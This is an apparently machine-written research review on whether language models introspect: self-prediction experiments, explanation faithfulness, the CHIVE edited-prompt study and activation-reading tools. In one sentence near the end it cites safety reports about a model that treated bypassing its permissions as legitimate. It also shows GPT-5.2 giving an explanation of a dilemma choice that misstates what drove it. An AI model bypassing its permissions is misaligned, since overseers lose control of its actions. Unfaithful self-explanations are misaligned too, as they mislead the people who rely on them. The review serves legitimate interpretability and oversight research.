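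Models predicted their own answers better than other models did when the answers were short and the other models tended to answer differently. They had no such advantage in the broadest test, which involved predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Predicting the second letter of an answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed the comparison that later studies have mostly followed. For example, they might ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate run, they gave it only the phrase. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u". For other questions, the model had to predict whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

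The model had to predict a property of the answer rather than the answer itself, because it could have given the answer by ignoring the word "suppose" and just completing the phrase. It also had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

Without training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. They gave no usable prediction for about half of the hypothetical questions, and these failures counted as errors. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompt it hadn't trained on. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions had to predict the second character of its continuations of a list of animals.

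Binder and colleagues then trained each model on the other's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples.

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama-3.1-70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicts its own answers 16.7 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicts them, and GPT-4o predicts its own answers 12.8 points more accurately than Llama predicts them. The average self-advantage is about 15 points, and because each model has the advantage on its own answers, general skill can't explain the result. More data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

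The self-trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. Suppose that a model, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. In one such test, self-training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while cross-training cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so a model couldn't have learned the spread from them directly. The improvement was smaller when Llama had to predict other properties.

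After training GPT-4o to predict its own answers, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions about what it would answer. On prompts where this changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that had only memorised a description of itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

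### Simulating an answer

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. In the mountain example, Llama's earlier layers would work out "Fuji" and its later layers would extract the "u". The researchers didn't look inside the models to check, but the failures fit this explanation, because a model can't work out a whole story before it writes the first word of its prediction. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response.

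Simulation would also explain why GPT-4o predicts Llama's answers badly. If GPT-4o would complete the phrase with "Kilimanjaro", it would get "i" by simulating itself, which is wrong for Llama. Llama's advantage would come from giving the same answers as the target, much as a copy's can in the experiment with exam hints.

A sibling model that gives mostly the same answers should therefore predict the target almost as well as the target predicts itself. Binder and colleagues didn't run that comparison, the behavioural counterpart of testing Llama-3-8B on Llama-3.1-8B's features. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed can't settle the question, because a model that simulates itself would automatically do so with its new weights.

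*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly objects that one model may predict its own outputs better than another model does because the two differ in training data or built-in biases, even if neither introspects. The paper studied language because linguists already rely on human introspection there, using speakers' sense of whether a sentence is acceptable to infer rules the speakers may be unable to state. It tested whether models could introspect without special training in predicting themselves, and found that they judged themselves no better than other models judged them.

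Song, Lederman and colleagues, who proposed the stricter definition of introspection, found the same for sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. Privileged information is hard to find here because the temperature applies only after the last layer has produced its scores. The model's activations can reflect the temperature only through the tokens already chosen, which any reader can see. A copy of the model might still have a small advantage, since it could detect that it assigns those tokens a low probability.

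The two negative results don't contradict *Looking Inward*, where self-prediction was also poor before training, but they limit what its positive result means. Binder and colleagues define introspection by comparison with a stronger model that has the target's training data. In practice, they gave the comparison model examples of the target's behaviour, and it couldn't run the target. The stricter definition would let it do so, which would give it the answer to nearly every question in the test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the self-predictions have no practical use for this reason.

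The trained skill was also narrow. In a benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves, it improved performance on one related task, predicting tokens, but did not consistently improve performance on the others. It did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves either.

### Explanations that help someone else predict

A model that can't predict its own answer to a new case may still be able to identify what influenced its answer to an earlier one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by measuring whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict its next answer. For example, the first model might read a short description of a patient, decide whether he has heart disease, and explain why. The second model sees this answer and predicts what the first would say about a similar patient who differs in at most two details, once without the explanation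 and once with it.

The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 10/30, or 33%. The study covered 18 models and used five models as observers. Its 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped.

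Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whichever model wrote it. The study therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same question.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
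| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The differences are statistically reliable but small. Other models' explanations provide about 88% to 95% of the benefit. For an observer who starts at 70% accuracy, the extra 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG would add only about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

Some of this advantage may come from written reasoning. A model that reasons before answering can reread that reasoning when it explains itself, while the other model has only its own reasoning to read. The Gemma 3 models don't write out their reasoning and still have an advantage, though theirs is the smallest of the five.

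The rival model in this study also had a harder task than the one in *Looking Inward*, because it had no training on the target's behaviour and was explaining its own answer. For example, two models might both diagnose heart disease, one mainly because of the patient's chest pain and the other because of his age. Even if the first model describes its own reasons accurately, its explanation will be misleading about the second. The results therefore suggest that explanations reflect something specific to the model that wrote them. They don't show that a model trained on the target's earlier answers would explain the target less well than the target explains itself. Such a model might soon learn how much weight the target puts on age.

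Between about 6% and 15% of models' own explanations still led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, again hitting the men.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

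These tests use questions that researchers designed in advance. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses from a target model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. A Claude model flags anything surprising, then tries to find the cause by editing the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and rerunning the target model after each edit.

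The claims to test come from the experiments. For Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the random-number function, one claim is that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. True claims come from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating model had selected each edit as worth trying.

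The test with Claude Opus 4.8, in which activation-reading tools failed to improve on the transcript, used claims of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues repeated it with two other companies' models as predictors, and the table gives the AUC for claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With Activation Oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
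| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions made no difference for Opus, and neither did an overnight search in which another Claude model tried to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

The predictors did use what the tools gave them. In one case, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc" when a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set, without naming a channel. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that the name had come from Gemma rather than the prompt and lowered its probability for the true claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

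In another case the descriptions helped. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained the same idea but no reference to decompilation, which suggested a memorised association. Opus then correctly predicted that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment alone.

On average these effects cancelled out. With the autoencoder, Opus was more likely to say that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. The descriptions contained some relevant hints, but these predicted the right answer with an AUC of only 0.60, and adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUC by 0.001.

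The Activation Oracle and the autoencoder are both self-explainers, but the test doesn't measure self-advantage, because no unrelated explainer read the same activations.

In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that companies mostly use these tools where no such check is possible. Anthropic's safety reports, for example, have used them to support the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. An activation might reveal that belief even if it doesn't reveal what caused the behaviour. But the claim reassures a reader only if the model would have respected its permissions had it not held that belief. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal conclusions of this kind as suggestive, and separating what a tool reveals from what the transcript already shows.

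### A rival trained on the same claims

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims to train models to predict themselves. Each model sees one of its own conversations and a claim about how an edit would change its behaviour, then answers yes or no. Training substantially improved both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, bringing them to within 0.03 AUC of Opus given the same transcripts.

The improvement extended to predictions about hints, which the training did not target. Qwen3-8B predicted whether removing a hint from the prompt would change its answer, and before training it predicted that it would almost every time. The figures below are calculated from the published error rates, using the fact that half of the cases in each test were positive.

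| Predictor of Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral question | Hint about an exam answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 87% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 83% |

On the moral questions, Qwen, an 8-billion-parameter model, predicted its own answers better than Opus, a far stronger model, did. Privileged access could explain this result, but so could a difference in training, because Opus had no examples of Qwen's behaviour to learn from.

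A fair comparison trains both models on the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 claims about Qwen and, separately, on the same number about Llama. They tested the resulting four models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. The model trained on claims about itself did no better than the other model on either set, and all four came close to Opus or matched it.

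Fine-tuning may have changed Qwen so much that it was no longer predicting itself. To check how much such changes matter, Karvonen and colleagues trained another version with a penalty for departing from Qwen's original responses. This version's ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same, but it predicted the effects of edits no better than the version trained without the penalty.

### Why exam hints gave a different result

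Li, Guo and colleagues had used the same two models and found a clear self-advantage in their hint experiment. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs, but they suggest the advantage may be fragile. *Looking Inward* supports this. When Binder and colleagues tested predictions of whether Llama-3.1-70B would change its answer after a user wrote "Are you sure?", Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

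They also suggest that the models may have had too little training. A model may have to learn the target's general habits before it can pick up any extra signal from its own states. Exam hints involve one kind of edit and one kind of response, so the habits are quick to learn. CHIVE's claims are so varied that 24,000 examples may not be enough. They could test this by training both models on more data, which should produce a self-advantage if they are right.

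The tasks also differ in how much a copy of the target gains by answering the question itself. In the hint experiment, the predictor didn't see the target's response, so a copy could gain information this way. In CHIVE, both predictors see what the target wrote and how often it behaves that way, so the other model already has much of the information a copy would have.

The rest is harder to simulate. The predictor would have to represent the edited prompt, predict responses of up to 500 tokens, and estimate how often they would show the behaviour, before answering "yes" or "no". Binder and colleagues' models failed at much simpler predictions about long responses.

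The yes/no format can't be the whole explanation, because in the hint experiment Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting whether Qwen's answer would change. A direct test would give all four of Karvonen and colleagues' trained models the exam hints and ask whether the target's answer changes and what it becomes. If the self-advantage returned only for naming the answer, the likely cause would be familiarity with the target's answers.

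CHIVE's selection of cases may also have made a self-advantage harder to detect. It favours behaviour with a cause that a reader can understand, and its filters remove cases such as a story whose heroine changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit. Karvonen and colleagues exclude these because they don't expect anyone to predict them from a property a reader could describe. But a model's idiosyncrasies are where a copy of it should predict better than a different model. The researchers report that their conclusions hold without the filters, although the earlier steps also select for behaviour with a clear cause.

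### When the models agree

A self-advantage can also be hard to detect because the models behave alike. If the names "max" and "min" lead Qwen and Llama to make the same mistake, Llama can predict Qwen's answer by working out its own. Only cases where the two models behave differently can show whether Qwen has information about itself that Llama lacks.

In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach and colleagues study this problem using activations more directly than the other studies here. They train a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a question is correct, using the hidden states of either that model or another one. No language model has to write an explanation, so differences in how well models write or follow instructions can't affect the result. On standard tests, the classifier does no better with the answering model's hidden states than with another model's.

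The overall score hides an advantage when the models are mostly right and wrong on the same questions. A hard question is hard for both, and either model's states can reveal that. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, then

overall lead = d × (lead where they differ) + (1 − d) × (lead where they agree)

Suppose the models differ on 10% of questions, and predictions from a model's own states are 10 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the other model's states on those questions, but no more accurate on the rest. The overall lead is then 1 point, which is about the standard error of an accuracy score on 1,500 questions. A researcher could easily report no effect, even though the model's states contained information about itself that the other model's states lacked.

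Testing only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong removes this dilution but can exaggerate the advantage. For example, the other model might recognise an obscure footballer when the answering model doesn't. A classifier trained on the other model's states across all the questions will have learned that signs of recognition usually mean the answering model is right too. On this subset they always mean the opposite, because only one model is right on each question. The classifier could then score worse than guessing, which would make the answering model's states look good by comparison. A third model's states, or a classifier that uses only the text of the question, would be a fairer baseline.

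The behavioural studies may differ partly because of how often the models they compare behave alike. Binder and colleagues chose tasks on which models respond differently, and found that models predicted themselves much better than other models did. CHIVE doesn't select claims for such differences. Karvonen and colleagues could run each edit on both Qwen and Llama and compare the predictors on edits that change the behaviour of only one. They would still need a third model trained on the same claims, since Llama would be wrong on every one of those edits if it predicted Qwen's reaction from its own.
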